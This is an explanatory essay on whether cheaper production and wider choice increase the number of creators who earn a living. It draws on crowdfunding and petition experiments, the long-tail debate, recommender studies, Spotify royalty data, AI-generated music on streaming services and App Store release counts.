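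The benefit of a head start grew more slowly than its size. In a second Kickstarter test, Van de Rijt's team gave projects no donation, one donation worth 1% of their goal, or four such donations from separate donors. Other donors then gave to 32%, 74% and 87% of the projects, respectively. The first donation added 42 percentage points, while the next three together added 13, a difference too small for the team to rule out chance. Some of this slowdown is unavoidable because a share cannot exceed 100%, but the odds of attracting another donor, which have no upper limit, also rose about sixfold with the first donation and little more than doubled with the next three. The team concluded that cumulative advantage may not produce extreme inequality without differences in quality or other advantages.

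The results for petitions on Change.org were weaker. The team added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 petitions, which then gained an average of 2.32 more, against 1.74 for the others. That difference was not statistically significant, so van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the test in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016). They used 400 petitions of their own about economic inequality, each starting with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. When people who signed more than one of these petitions were excluded, petitions that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. The effect was statistically significant but tiny, at about one more signature for every 150 extra at the start.

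This conflicts less with the Kickstarter results than it appears to. On Kickstarter, the first donation accounted for most of the effect, but no petition in the second study started from zero, so the study could not measure the effect of the first few signatures. Van de Rijt and colleagues also kept the totals too low for any petition to reach the site's list of popular petitions. This isolated the effect of seeing other people's signatures but excluded the extra visibility that popular petitions normally get.

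The results from the four sites do not show who earns a living. A Kickstarter project with two or three small donations may still be far from its goal. The results also do not show whether the additional donations were new money or would otherwise have gone to other projects, which matters if donors have a fixed budget.

### Markets that newcomers can enter

Music Lab's 48 songs were all available from the start, whereas new products keep entering real markets. Two later experiments let new products enter. In one, Epstein and colleagues built a website where visitors could create pictures of imaginary animals with an AI image generator and vote for the ones they liked. In 2020, 549 people cast 2,370 votes in 16 separate worlds. The researchers had planned for 1,000 people but stopped early because too few visitors came.

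Showing the votes raised the Gini coefficient from 0.62 to about 0.70 and made an animal's success less predictable. The lists ranked animals by votes whether or not visitors could see the totals, so position alone cannot explain the result. New animals added by visitors received 71% of all votes. A rule that reserved 30 of the 60 display places for the most recent arrivals probably helped them.

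*Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest of these experiments, in which every participant was a producer. Each of 1,008 people looked at up to 12 small black-and-white images, picked one, changed up to 24 of its 256 pixels and added the result to the market. The researchers asked them to make images that later participants would pick. In half of the 128 markets, participants could see how often others had picked each image. The Gini coefficient was 0.69 in those markets and 0.61 in the others.

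Visible popularity also changed what people made. They built on popular images more often, and the odds that they turned an image into something fundamentally different were 16% lower. The images in these markets were more alike, and for most of the experiment outside raters found them less attractive and less creative. By contrast, Epstein and colleagues had found that worlds with visible votes favored a wider range of animals, possibly because their visitors mostly voted. Gautheron and colleagues had every participant modify an existing image, so a preference for popular work led directly to imitation.

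None of these experiments varied the number of entrants. Visitors chose from 60 animals or at most 12 images, regardless of how many others people had made, so the results cannot show how cheaper production affects the number of winners. The closest evidence comes from comparing separate studies. Epstein and colleagues describe a laboratory study with only ten songs that found no effect of social influence, which they attribute to participants having time to try every song. Participants were also supervised, which may have made them choose more carefully. Salganik and colleagues suspected that 48 songs were too few to show the full effect of social influence.

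Salganik and Watts asked what would happen with 48,000 songs. Participants in the second Music Lab experiment played songs 25,860 times, an average of about 540 plays per song. If the same number of plays were spread over 48,000 songs, at least 22,140 songs would go unheard, regardless of quality.

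## Online retail and the first dispute over the long tail

Online shops widened choice years before production became cheap, because it cost them little to keep a product on sale. *The Long Tail*, Chris Anderson's October 2004 article in *Wired*, described how physical space had limited choice until then. A record shop had to sell at least two copies of a CD a year to pay the rent on half an inch of shelf, and a cinema needed about 1,500 people over two weeks to pay for a screen. The average Blockbuster video shop carried fewer than 3,000 DVDs, and the average Barnes & Noble bookshop carried 130,000 titles.

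An online shop can keep a slow-selling product on a server or in a distant warehouse for almost nothing, and customers can find it by typing its name. Much of what customers gained access to this way was old. In the Netflix data that Tan and Netessine studied, about 1,000 new films came out in an average year, but about 3,000 films received their first rating. This limits how far the early evidence applies to a large increase in new products. The owner of a 1970s album has usually recovered its costs, so any further sale is a gain, but the maker of a new product still has costs to recover.

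### The value of obscure books

Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith (2003), in *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy*, estimated what the wider choice of books was worth to readers. Amazon kept its sales figures secret but published each book's sales rank. The researchers obtained actual sales for a few hundred titles from a publisher and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of sales and rank:

$$\ln(\text{weekly sales}) = 10.526 - 0.871\,\ln(\text{rank})$$

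By this formula, the top book sold about 37,000 copies a week, the 1,000th about 91 and the 100,000th fewer than two. A large bookshop stocked up to about 100,000 titles, while Amazon listed 2.3 million. By the same formula, books ranked beyond 100,000 made up 39% of Amazon's book sales.

To turn those sales into consumer surplus, the researchers assumed that a 1% rise in a book's price always cuts its sales by the same percentage, *ε*. This assumption gives

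$$\text{surplus} = \frac{\text{spending}}{\varepsilon - 1}$$

Profit margins in publishing implied a price elasticity of demand, *ε*, between 1.56 and 1.79. Readers spent about $580 million on obscure books online in 2000, so their surplus was between $731 million and $1.03 billion. That was seven to ten times what they gained from stronger competition and lower prices.

The result depends heavily on the slope of the line. If it were 0.8 instead of 0.871, obscure books would make up 49% of sales, and if it were 1, they would make up 21%. When Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith repeated the analysis with 2008 data, they found that the line bends, with sales falling faster among obscure books than among popular ones. They still put the obscure books' share at 36.7%, and they estimated that the surplus had grown at least fivefold since 2000. Both estimates assume these books were unavailable without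 the internet, although readers could have ordered some through a shop or borrowed them from a library.

The writers of obscure books gained much less than their readers. Some of these books sold fewer than two copies a week, or under 90 a year, and more than two million titles ranked even lower.

### Anderson's claim

Anderson named the long tail and gave it a more ambitious interpretation, writing that work once "beneath the threshold of commercial viability" could increasingly find a market. Anderson also made two more specific claims in the article: that nearly everything on sale online finds some buyer, and that the many products outside the hits can add up to a larger market than the hits themselves. The second claim is more cautious in a later wording, quoted by Given and McCutcheon, in which the niches form "a market rivalling the hits".

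As evidence, Anderson reported that a fifth of Netflix rentals came from outside its top 3,000 titles. The music service Rhapsody streamed more songs from outside its top 10,000 than from within it. More than half of Amazon's book sales supposedly came from outside its top 130,000 titles, but that figure is probably too high, since the 2003 formula gives about 36%.

The evidence that nearly everything sells came from the head of Ecast, the jukebox company, who liked to ask what percentage of the top 10,000 titles in an online store would sell or rent at least once a month. The answer was 99%. Tan and Netessine cite a 2008 report of an industry study in which 80% of the digital songs on offer sold no copies. Both figures could be true of the same store, because the top 10,000 titles are by definition the ones that sell best.

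Anderson's argument about viability works better for shops than for makers, because a shop with no shelf space or manufacturing to pay for earns the same margin on a flop as on a hit. The article's closest parallel to today's cheap entry is MP3.com, a site founded in 1997 that let anyone upload music. Struggling bands mostly failed to find new audiences there. Anderson blamed the lack of hits, which give visitors a familiar place to start. He concluded that a service needs both hits and niches, with recommendations to lead people from one to the other.

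Anderson also expected total demand to grow. When Rhapsody briefly cut the price of a track from 99 cents to 49, it sold three times as many tracks, so customers spent almost 50% more. Rhapsody lost money on the test because it still owed record labels and publishers 73 cents for each one.

### Elberse's reply

Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School challenged Anderson in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2008. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Long Tail Tale* summarizes the evidence, which included more than 32 million plays on Rhapsody over three months. The top 10% of tracks received 78% of plays, and the top 1% received 32%. At Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by mail, about 150 titles accounted for nearly a fifth of rentals.

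Elberse also looked at who chose the obscure titles. The sociologist William McPhee had argued in the 1960s that occasional customers stick to popular products, while frequent ones are more willing to explore. The rental data fitted this, as people who rented at least 50 films in six months tried rarely rented titles. But they, like everyone else, rated those films lower than popular ones.

Tan and Netessine found much the same at Netflix, although the effect of heavy use was small. If a customer rated five more films a month, the typical film they rated was about 0.45% further down the popularity ranking. Customers also gave higher average ratings in months when they rated more popular films, which counts against Anderson's suggestion that people like what they find more as they move away from the mainstream. Obscure films can still be valuable to the people who choose them, since someone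 who has already seen the hits may get more from an unfamiliar film than from watching a favorite again.

*Superstars and Underdogs* (Elberse and Oberholzer-Gee, 2006), a study of American video sales from 2000 to 2005, also found growth in the tail. Reason's *A Long Tail Made of Tinsel?* reports that the number of titles selling only a few copies a week doubled, but the number selling none quadrupled. CBS News' *Wagging the Long Tail* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the tail was growing longer and flatter, while success was concentrated in "ever fewer" best sellers.

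### A fixed number or a percentage

Anderson replied that Elberse had drawn the line between hits and tail in the wrong place, according to Techdirt's *Selling To The Long Tail Doesn't Mean You Ignore The Hits* (2008). Anderson wanted to draw it at what a physical shop could stock. One percent of Rhapsody's million tracks is 10,000, about as many as a typical Wal-Mart carried, according to a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Has “The Long Tail” been refuted?* (2008). If those 10,000 tracks received 32% of plays, the other 68% went to music that the store did not carry. Elberse's data therefore support Anderson's claim that Rhapsody streamed more music from outside its top 10,000 tracks than from within them.

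The Rhapsody figures also show that a power law, which the Amazon study used, describes such markets poorly. Under a power law that gave the top 10% of tracks their actual 78% of plays, the top 1% would have received almost 60%, nearly twice its actual share. Plays were spread more evenly among the popular tracks than a power law implies, and dropped off faster among the obscure ones.

Over time, the two ways of drawing the line can even produce opposite trends, and the Australian DVD sales were not the only case.

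| | Share of a fixed number of titles | Share of a percentage of titles |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix ratings, 2000 to 2005 | Top 500: 71% to 48% | Top 1%: 14% to 26% |
| Australian DVD revenue, 2002 to 2011 | Top 1,000: 84% to 53% | Top 10%: 70% to 78% |
| Australian book revenue, 2003 to 2011 | Top 50,000: 91% to 85% | Top 10%: 83% to 88% |

Tan and Netessine found the same split among individual Netflix customers, who over time rated films further down the popularity ranking, but not as fast as the ranking grew. The share of Netflix's catalog with at least one rating in the data fell from 58% in 2002 to 32% in 2005, while the number of rated films rose from 8,418 to 17,768. The data cover only about a tenth of all ratings, so some films without a rating may have had viewers.

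Most of the apparent conflict over top shares disappears once both sides use the same measure. Elberse and Oberholzer-Gee's finding that fewer videos became hits is harder to explain away, because their definition of a hit did not expand with the catalog. According to Tan and Netessine, Elberse and Oberholzer-Gee ranked videos by weekly sales across all six years together, so a hit had to reach the same level of sales in 2005 as in 2000. Their finding is evidence that the number of winners can fall, at least when the threshold is high.

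Neither way of drawing the line shows whether makers in the tail could earn a living. Given and McCutcheon found that the share of Australian DVD revenue from titles outside the top 2,500 rose from 3% to 30% between 2002 and 2011. But by 2011 there were about 33,500 such titles, and total DVD revenue was a little under 1 billion Australian dollars, so the average title in the tail brought in less than 9,000 Australian dollars before the shop and the distributor took their cut. Appleyard (2014), in *The long tail cut short*, a review of Elberse's book *Blockbusters*, reports that of eight million music tracks sold as downloads in North America in 2011, 95% sold fewer than 100 copies. At 99 cents a copy, each of those tracks brought in less than $99, to be split among everyone involved.

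### The same products online and on paper

An online shop usually has both a larger stock and better search than a physical one, so comparing their sales mixes the effects of the two. In *Goodbye Pareto Principle, Hello Long Tail* (2011), Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester separated these effects by studying a clothing retailer that sold the same products at the same prices through its website and a paper catalog. Website sales were spread more evenly across products than catalog sales.

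In the version of the study that Tan and Netessine describe, the catalog sold 7.7 million items and the website sold 0.7 million. Because low sales alone can make a channel look more concentrated, the researchers compared random samples of 100,000 items from each.

Customers who used the website's search and recommendation tools also bought more niche products. Some may already have had unusual tastes, so this does not prove that the tools changed what they bought. Still, a larger stock cannot explain the gap between the channels. Easier search is a likely reason, since a paper catalog shows every customer the same pages in the same order.

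### Recommendations

Recommendations reach people who were not searching for the product. Anderson opened the article with the example of *Touching the Void*, a 1988 mountaineering book that was almost out of print when Jon Krakauer published *Into Thin Air* a decade later. Amazon began suggesting the older book to people who liked the newer one, and by 2004 *Touching the Void* was outselling *Into Thin Air* by more than two to one. Netflix attributed 60% of its rentals to recommendations.

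The usual method, collaborative filtering, recommends what similar customers have bought. It has little to go on for a product that nobody has bought yet. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar modeled what follows. In a simple version, there are two products, A and B. A customer follows the site's recommendation with probability *r*, and otherwise picks A with probability *p*. The site always recommends the current best seller, so the chance that the next customer buys A is

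$$P(A) = \begin{cases}(1-r)\,p + r & \text{if A leads}\\ (1-r)\,p & \text{if B leads}\end{cases}$$

Suppose 60% of customers would choose product A over product B on their own, but a quarter of all customers buy whichever one the site recommends. If A gets ahead, its share of sales settles at 70%. If B gets ahead by luck, A's share settles at 45%, and the site keeps recommending the product that fewer people would have chosen on their own.

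Fleder and Hosanagar also showed that each customer can buy a wider variety of products while sales across the market become more concentrated. For example, four readers might each have a different favorite author and buy two of that author's books. Each author then sells two books and has a quarter of the market. An online bookstore then persuades each reader to replace one of those books with a recommended one. It recommends author A to the three who don't already read A, and author B to the one who does. Each reader now reads two authors instead of one. But A sells four books, B two, and the others one each, so A's share has doubled to half the market.

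Later field experiments have produced both outcomes. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of podcast recommendations on Spotify. One group received suggestions based on the music they listened to, and the other saw podcasts popular with people of similar age and background. The personalized suggestions raised the number of podcast streams by 29%. They made each listener's choices 12% less diverse but the choices of all listeners together 6% more diverse, the reverse of the pattern in the four-reader example.

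Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, ran an experiment with more than a million customers of a large North American retailer. Collaborative filtering made sales more concentrated than they were without recommendations, even in some cases where individual customers bought a wider range. Sales of niche products rose, but sales of popular ones rose more. For example, if a niche product's sales rise from 10 to 12 while a popular one's rise from 100 to 150, the niche product's share of the two falls from 9% to 7%, though its maker is still better off.

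The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they used different comparisons. Spotify compared personal recommendations with a list of popular podcasts, which already steers people towards the same few titles, while the retailer compared recommendations with none. Personal recommendations can therefore spread demand more widely than a popularity list does and still leave it more concentrated than it would be without recommendations.

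Older evidence from Amazon supports the long tail. Tan and Netessine cite a 2009 study in which Oestreicher-Singer and Sundararajan compared 200 product categories and found that sales were more evenly spread where recommendations had more influence. The study did not assign recommendations at random, so more varied tastes among customers in some categories may explain both the greater influence of recommendations and the more even sales.

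## Music streaming and the number of artists who earn a living

A record shop earns more when it sells another album, but a streaming service usually earns nothing extra when a subscriber plays another song, because the subscriber has already paid for the month. Plays mainly determine how the service divides the money among artists. Streaming therefore closely matches the free-entry example, in which many makers share a total *R*, except that here the total has grown.

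Spotify pays about 70% of its revenue to rights holders, according to Hypebot (2025). These are the labels, distributors, publishers and collecting societies that represent artists and songwriters. There is no fixed rate per play. As awesomeitv's *Spotify Loud & Clear 2026* (2026) explains, payments depend on an artist's share of all listening on the service:

$$\text{payment} = \text{pool} \times \frac{\text{the artist's plays}}{\text{all plays}}$$

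Suppose 100 subscribers pay $10 a month each, and the service puts $700 of that into the royalty pool. They play 70,000 songs, so each play is worth 1 cent, and a band with 7,000 plays earns $70. Then the same subscribers play 30,000 more songs, all by new artists. Each play is now worth 0.7 cents and the band earns $49, even though its fans listen to it as much as before. If those extra 30,000 plays had come from 43 new subscribers who each played about as many songs as the first 100, the pool would have grown to about $1,000 and the band would still have earned $70.

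A song that nobody plays takes nothing from the pool, so the number of tracks on a service is a poor guide to dilution. Dilution depends on how many plays the new tracks attract. Amazon's e-book subscription, Kindle Unlimited, also pays authors from a shared pool.

### Artists above each income level

Spotify publishes a yearly royalty report, Loud & Clear. The table combines the 2025 figures from Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026) with earlier figures from Radio X (2023), MarketBeat (2024) and Music Business Worldwide (2025). The amounts include both recording and songwriting royalties.

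| | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists above $1,000 | 91,200 | | | | 303,200 |
| Above $10,000 | 23,400 | about 57,000 | 66,000 | 71,200 | 81,100 |
| Above $100,000 | 4,300 | | 11,600 | 12,500 | 13,800 |
| Above $1 million | 460 | 1,060 | 1,250 | almost 1,500 | 1,540 |
| Above $10 million | 10 | | | | 80 |
| Total paid out | | | $9 billion | $10 billion | over $11 billion |
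| Uploaders to date | | | about 10 million | almost 12 million | about 13 million |

The number of winners on Spotify is not fixed. The number of artists at every income level from $1,000 to $1 million more than tripled between 2017 and 2025. Part of the increase is due to inflation, as US consumer prices rose by about 31% over those years. An artist needed roughly $13,100 in 2025 to match $10,000 in 2017. Interpolating between Spotify's income levels suggests that about 66,000 artists earned that much, which is 2.8 times the 2017 number, compared with 3.5 times before adjusting for inflation.

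Growth in Spotify's payouts explains most of the recent increase in the number of artists above each earnings level. Between 2023 and 2025, payouts rose by about 22%. The number of artists above $10,000 rose by 23%, the number above $100,000 by 19% and the number above $1 million by 23%. In each of the three years, there were between 7,100 and 7,400 artists above $10,000 for every billion dollars Spotify paid out. The number of people who had ever uploaded music grew by about 30%, with no visible effect on that ratio. This matches the Zipf example, where the number of winners rises in proportion to spending. Because payouts and entry grew together, nobody has yet seen what happens to the number of winners on Spotify when entry keeps growing but payouts do not.

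The share of uploaders who passed $10,000 shows no clear trend. It was about 0.66% in 2023, 0.59% in 2024 and 0.62% in 2025, but the uploader counts are too rough for such small differences to mean much. The counts also include everyone who has ever uploaded a track, even people who gave up years ago. Nearly 8 million of the 13 million uploaders have released fewer than ten songs. Without them, the share for 2025 would be about 1.6%.

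Spotify prefers to compare the artists who passed $10,000 with an estimated 250,000 professional or aspiring professional artists, which puts the share at 32%. The estimate is the midpoint between the number of artists with at least ten songs and 10,000 monthly listeners and the number who had listed a live or virtual event. The listener threshold leaves out many artists who tried and failed, so a newcomer's odds are probably worse than 32%.

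### Whether the top pulled away

The number of artists earning above $10 million grew eightfold, much faster than the number above any lower level. This does not by itself show that the top is taking a larger share. The gap could appear even if all incomes grew at the same rate, because higher income levels have more artists just below them for each artist already above. If every artist's income in 2025 had been ten times higher, the number above $10,000 would have been 3.7 times as large (303,200 instead of 81,100), while the number above $1 million would have been nine times as large (13,800 instead of 1,540).

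Comparing artists at the same rank over time gives the opposite impression. The 100,000th-highest-earning artist made about $350 in 2015 and more than $7,300 in 2025, according to Spotify (2026). A Spotify executive told Music Business Worldwide that this roughly 21-fold increase was three times the growth of the 10th-ranked artist. But as the number of artists grows, the top 100,000 become a smaller fraction of them, just as the top 1,000 DVDs became a smaller fraction of the titles on sale in Australia. The comparison shows that more artists earn a moderate amount, but it is little evidence of how the typical uploader fares.

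### From royalties to a living

Spotify doesn't know what artists keep after labels, distributors and publishers take their cuts. It estimates that it accounts for about 30% of the world's recorded music revenue, so an artist with $10,000 in Spotify royalties may generate a little over $30,000 from all recordings. That could support someone who keeps nearly all of it. An artist whose contract leaves them a quarter would need about $40,000 from Spotify for the same income, and a four-piece band would have to split that income four ways.

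Raising the viability threshold to $40,000 reduces the number of winners but hardly changes the trend. Music Business Worldwide reported that 22,100 artists generated at least $50,000 in 2024, three times as many as in 2017. Interpolating from that figure gives an estimate of about 30,000 artists above $40,000 in 2025, compared with about 10,500 who earned as much in 2017, after adjusting for inflation.

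Some of these artists may already have been earning a living from music before they earned it from streaming. Spotify's payouts grew more than twice as fast as the industry's other sources of income in 2025, so its share of the total rose. An artist who used to live on CD sales and now lives on streaming raises Spotify's count but not the number of musicians who earn a living. That number has probably grown more slowly than the table suggests.

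Spotify's counts also mix old and new artists. Around half of the artists who uploaded music in 2025 were first-time uploaders, but more than 90% of the royalties for self-releasing artists went to people who had been releasing music for over a year. Spotify's published totals don't show how many of each year's newcomers eventually reach $10,000.

### The minimum of 1,000 plays

Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only for tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous twelve months. Spotify said it wanted to stop people from using automated plays to collect royalties, according to The Quietus' *Spotify Removes 75 Million 'Spam' Tracks Amid AI Crackdown*, which also reports criticism of the change.

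The rule applies to each track separately. If a play is worth $0.003, a common rough estimate, the owner of a track just below the minimum loses about $3 a year. A songwriter with 20 songs that each get 900 plays loses $54, while someone with one song that gets 1,000 plays still earns $3. The minimum mostly affects hobbyists, beginners and artists with many little-played songs, none of whom were close to earning a living from those tracks.

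The minimum of 1,000 plays per track also affects people who upload music in bulk. Someone with 10,000 tracks that each got 900 plays could once have collected about $27,000 a year without any single track attracting notice, but would now collect nothing.

Spotify gives the money it withholds from tracks below the minimum to tracks that meet it. Hypebot reports that this money made up 0.25% of Spotify's payments. On payouts of $10 billion, that is about $25 million. An artist who already earned $10,000 would gain about $25, so the rule can't have lifted many people over an income threshold.

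### AI-generated music

Song generators such as Suno and Udio can produce a finished track from a short description. The French service Deezer began detecting such music at the start of 2025 and publishes the most detailed figures. Writing for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) reported that in October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. Those tracks drew only 1% to 3% of plays.

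Deezer counted more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. It tagged 13.4 million of them in 2025, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. That leaves almost 29 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about 118,000 a day, which is well above the reported daily rate, possibly because Deezer also found older tracks it had missed.

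Deezer judged that up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning they did not come from real listeners. This fraud is profitable because streaming services pool subscription fees and divide them according to plays. A play counts once it passes 30 seconds, so an automated account that repeats a 31-second track continuously can produce about 84,000 plays a month. At $0.003 each, they would bring in about $250, far more than the subscription costs. Cheap production lets the fraudster spread the plays over dozens of tracks, which makes the fraud harder to spot.

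Deezer excludes the plays it recognizes as fraudulent from royalty payments. If AI tracks draw 3% of plays and 85% of those are fraudulent, genuine plays of AI music make up less than 0.5% of the total. An artist who would otherwise earn $10,000 loses less than $50 to AI music. So far AI music has reduced other artists' royalties very little, even though it makes up about half of new deliveries on the busiest days.

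Deezer keeps AI music out of recommendations and editorial playlists, so the music's low share of plays doesn't prove that listeners dislike it. AI music can find an audience when it is recommended. On Spotify, personalized recommendations and popular playlists helped an AI act called The Velvet Sundown draw millions of plays within weeks in 2025 (Michigan Public, *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*, 2026).

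AI-generated music has also reached many listeners without their knowledge. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, almost 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of eight countries, 74% of streaming users believed they had none. The people surveyed were a different group from those who joined Deezer, and one track among hundreds takes few plays from other artists, so this is evidence of wide exposure rather than heavy listening.

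The forecast losses are much larger than the losses so far. Deezer cites a study by CISAC, an international body for authors' royalty societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy, which estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. For streaming royalties to fall that much through dilution alone, AI tracks would have to take about a quarter of paid plays.

### How the services respond

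Streaming services limit AI music in different ways, and only some affect payment. Apple Music introduced transparency tags in March 2026 (Stereogum, *Tidal Says It Won't Monetize AI-Generated Music*, 2026), and YouTube Music later added labels (McNeal, *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, 2026). A label changes royalties only if listeners act on it. Some probably would, since 41% of streaming users in Deezer's survey wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music. Deezer plans to add a setting by the end of 2026 that removes such music from search results.

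Spotify mainly makes AI personas less visible. In September 2026 it began to put an "AI Persona" badge on artist profiles that appear to represent an invented person, and by default it leaves those artists out of recommendations. Spotify said the badge concerns the artist's public identity, not how the music was made, so a real musician who uses AI tools doesn't receive one. Houghton (2026) reports in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* that Spotify still pays ordinary royalties for legitimate plays of AI music.

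Spotify also said in October that it had kept more than 50 million spam or low-effort tracks out of recommendations in 2026. It reported deleting another 75 million, but EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) points out that it didn't say over what period. Spotify had also reported 75 million deletions for the year to September 2025, so adding the two deletion figures could count the same tracks twice.

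Other services delete AI tracks. Bandcamp banned AI-generated music in January 2026. Tidal stopped paying for it in June and announced in November that it would delete about 27 million tracks and block distributors from uploading fully AI-generated audio, according to Resnikoff (2026), in *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music*. Deezer said in July that it would remove AI tracks linked to fraud and those nobody had played for six months. Removing unplayed tracks does not raise any artist's pay, because those tracks had no share of the pool.

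Every approach that singles out AI music depends on recognizing it. Spotify acknowledges that detection tools have limits, and it also uses upload patterns and listener feedback. A platform that mistakes a human newcomer's music for AI music could deny them the recommendations they need to find a first audience.

### Paying only the artists each subscriber plays

Many artists object to pooling because a subscriber's money can go mostly to music that the subscriber never plays. Suppose two subscribers each add $7 to the pool. One plays a jazz trio 20 times, and the other plays a pop star 980 times. The star gets $13.72 and the trio gets 28 cents. Under user-centric payment, the service would divide each subscriber's money only among the artists that subscriber played, so the star and the trio would get $7 each.

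In 2020, the Union of Musicians and Allied Workers, an American group, called on Spotify to adopt user-centric payment and to pay at least one cent per play. The second demand would be much harder to meet. If Spotify now pays $0.003 per play, paying a cent would take more than twice its revenue unless it raised prices or people listened less.

User-centric payment helps artists whose fans listen to little else or don't listen much, and these aren't always small artists. If the jazz fan were the one with 980 plays, the switch would reduce the trio's income by almost half. Studies of film rentals found that heavy users explore more obscure titles. If heavy music listeners do the same, pooling already gives little-known artists some extra money.

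In 2021, France's Centre national de la musique, a public body, used data from streaming services to estimate the effects of switching to user-centric payment, which divides each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber plays. The switch would have cut the royalties of the ten most-played artists by about 17% and raised those of artists outside the top 10,000 by about 5% on average. Most artists outside the top 10,000 would have gained a few euros a year. If everyone near the $10,000 level on Spotify had earned 5% more in 2025, about 2,700 more artists would have passed it. The number of artists above that level actually rose by 9,900 that year, mostly because the royalty pool grew.

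A stronger argument for user-centric payment may be that it makes fraud less profitable. An automated account that can draw $250 a month from a shared pool could then redirect only its own subscription fee. The fraudster would get back about 70% of that fee, and would need stolen or free accounts to make a profit.

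## New mobile apps and how much they are used

On Spotify, payouts grew along with the number of artists, so it was hard to see the separate effect of extra entry. That effect is easier to see on Apple's App Store, where the number of new apps doubled in the first half of 2026 while downloads rose by only 2%, according to estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower reported in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026).

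### Releases since 2016

The recent rise in new apps follows a long decline. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* and Sellers's (2026) *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* give Sensor Tower's estimates of new iPhone and iPad (iOS) apps. Appfigures, a rival firm, gives its own counts in *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year*.

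| | Sensor Tower | Appfigures |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 890,000 | over 1 million |
| 2017 | | 731,000 |
| 2018 | | 474,000 |
| 2020 | | 491,000 |
| 2022 | about 420,000 | 434,000 |
| 2023 | | 424,000 |
| 2024 | about 460,000 | 448,000 |
| 2025 | about 600,000 | 557,000 (to early December) |
| First half of 2026 | about 560,000 | |

The 2024 figure is derived from the 30% growth Sensor Tower reported for 2025. If releases continue at their early 2026 pace, this year's total will be about 1.1 million, well above the 2016 record in Sensor Tower's data.

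Appfigures attributes the decline to crowded categories and apps being harder to discover, which led would-be developers to think they were unlikely to succeed. This explanation fits the free-entry model. The pandemic interrupted the decline only briefly.

The two firms disagree about 2025 mainly because Appfigures published its count on December 5. At the same daily rate, the 557,000 apps it had counted by then would become about 600,000 by the end of the year, the same as Sensor Tower's estimate. The gap of at least 110,000 apps in 2016 must have another cause, likely how each firm counts apps that later left the store. Demirer and colleagues note that even weekly snapshots of the catalog can miss an app that comes and goes within days.

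Sensor Tower and Appfigures report similar recent growth in iOS apps. Sensor Tower counted 235,800 new iOS apps in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Tilley's article in The Information. Appfigures put the increase at 80% on iOS and 60% across Apple's and Google's stores combined, according to Tech Edition's *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave*. Subtracting Sensor Tower's first quarter from its half-year total leaves about 324,000 apps for the second quarter, so growth was still accelerating. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* advises taking such estimates "with a large grain of salt" but finds the boom believable. Demirer and colleagues used a third company's data and found that releases rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, which fits Sensor Tower's average of 93,000 a month over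 the half-year.

AI coding agents may not be the only cause. Appfigures also credits subscriptions, which it considers a dependable source of income even for small developers, and social video, which can make an unknown app popular without paid advertising. Both would raise the income that makers expect, which increases the number of apps in the free-entry formula, just as a lower entry cost does. But the timing points mostly to the agents. MacStories notes that the surge at the end of 2025 coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, a model popular for coding. Sensor Tower data in The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* show three flat years before 2025, then growth that reached 60% in December.

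### Why total downloads reveal little

App Store downloads grew 3% to 35.4 billion in 2025 and 2% to 17.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Sensor Tower estimates that Sellers reports. Phone users spent an average of 3.6 hours a day in apps in 2025 and used an average of 34 apps a month, according to Sensor Tower's figures for both stores in *State of Mobile 2026 report shows AI chatbot search and assistant growth*. Time spent in a new app usually has to come from time spent in those apps or on something other than the phone.

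Total downloads can stay nearly flat even if people want the new apps, because the total is so large, and so much of it goes to established apps, that a typical new app hardly affects it. Growth of 2% in half a year is about 345 million downloads. The store gained about 280,000 more new apps than in the same months of 2025, so that growth would be enough to give each of the extra apps more than 1,200 downloads. To see how new apps fare, researchers have to follow each cohort separately, as Demirer and colleagues did after studying how much AI tools help developers finish software.

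### From more code to more releases

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who began using an AI coding tool in 2022 or 2025. They distinguished three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete an assigned task alone. They had subscription or usage records for some tools from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. For the others, they looked for public traces of use, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads when it starts.

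People often try a new tool when they are busy, so simply comparing their output before and after would exaggerate the tool's effect. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a developer who never visibly adopted any of the tools and who had submitted code on the same date, or in the same week, one year earlier. From these candidates, they chose the one with the most similar activity over the previous eleven weeks. They used the earlier year because many developers in 2025 may have been using AI privately, which would have hidden part of its effect.

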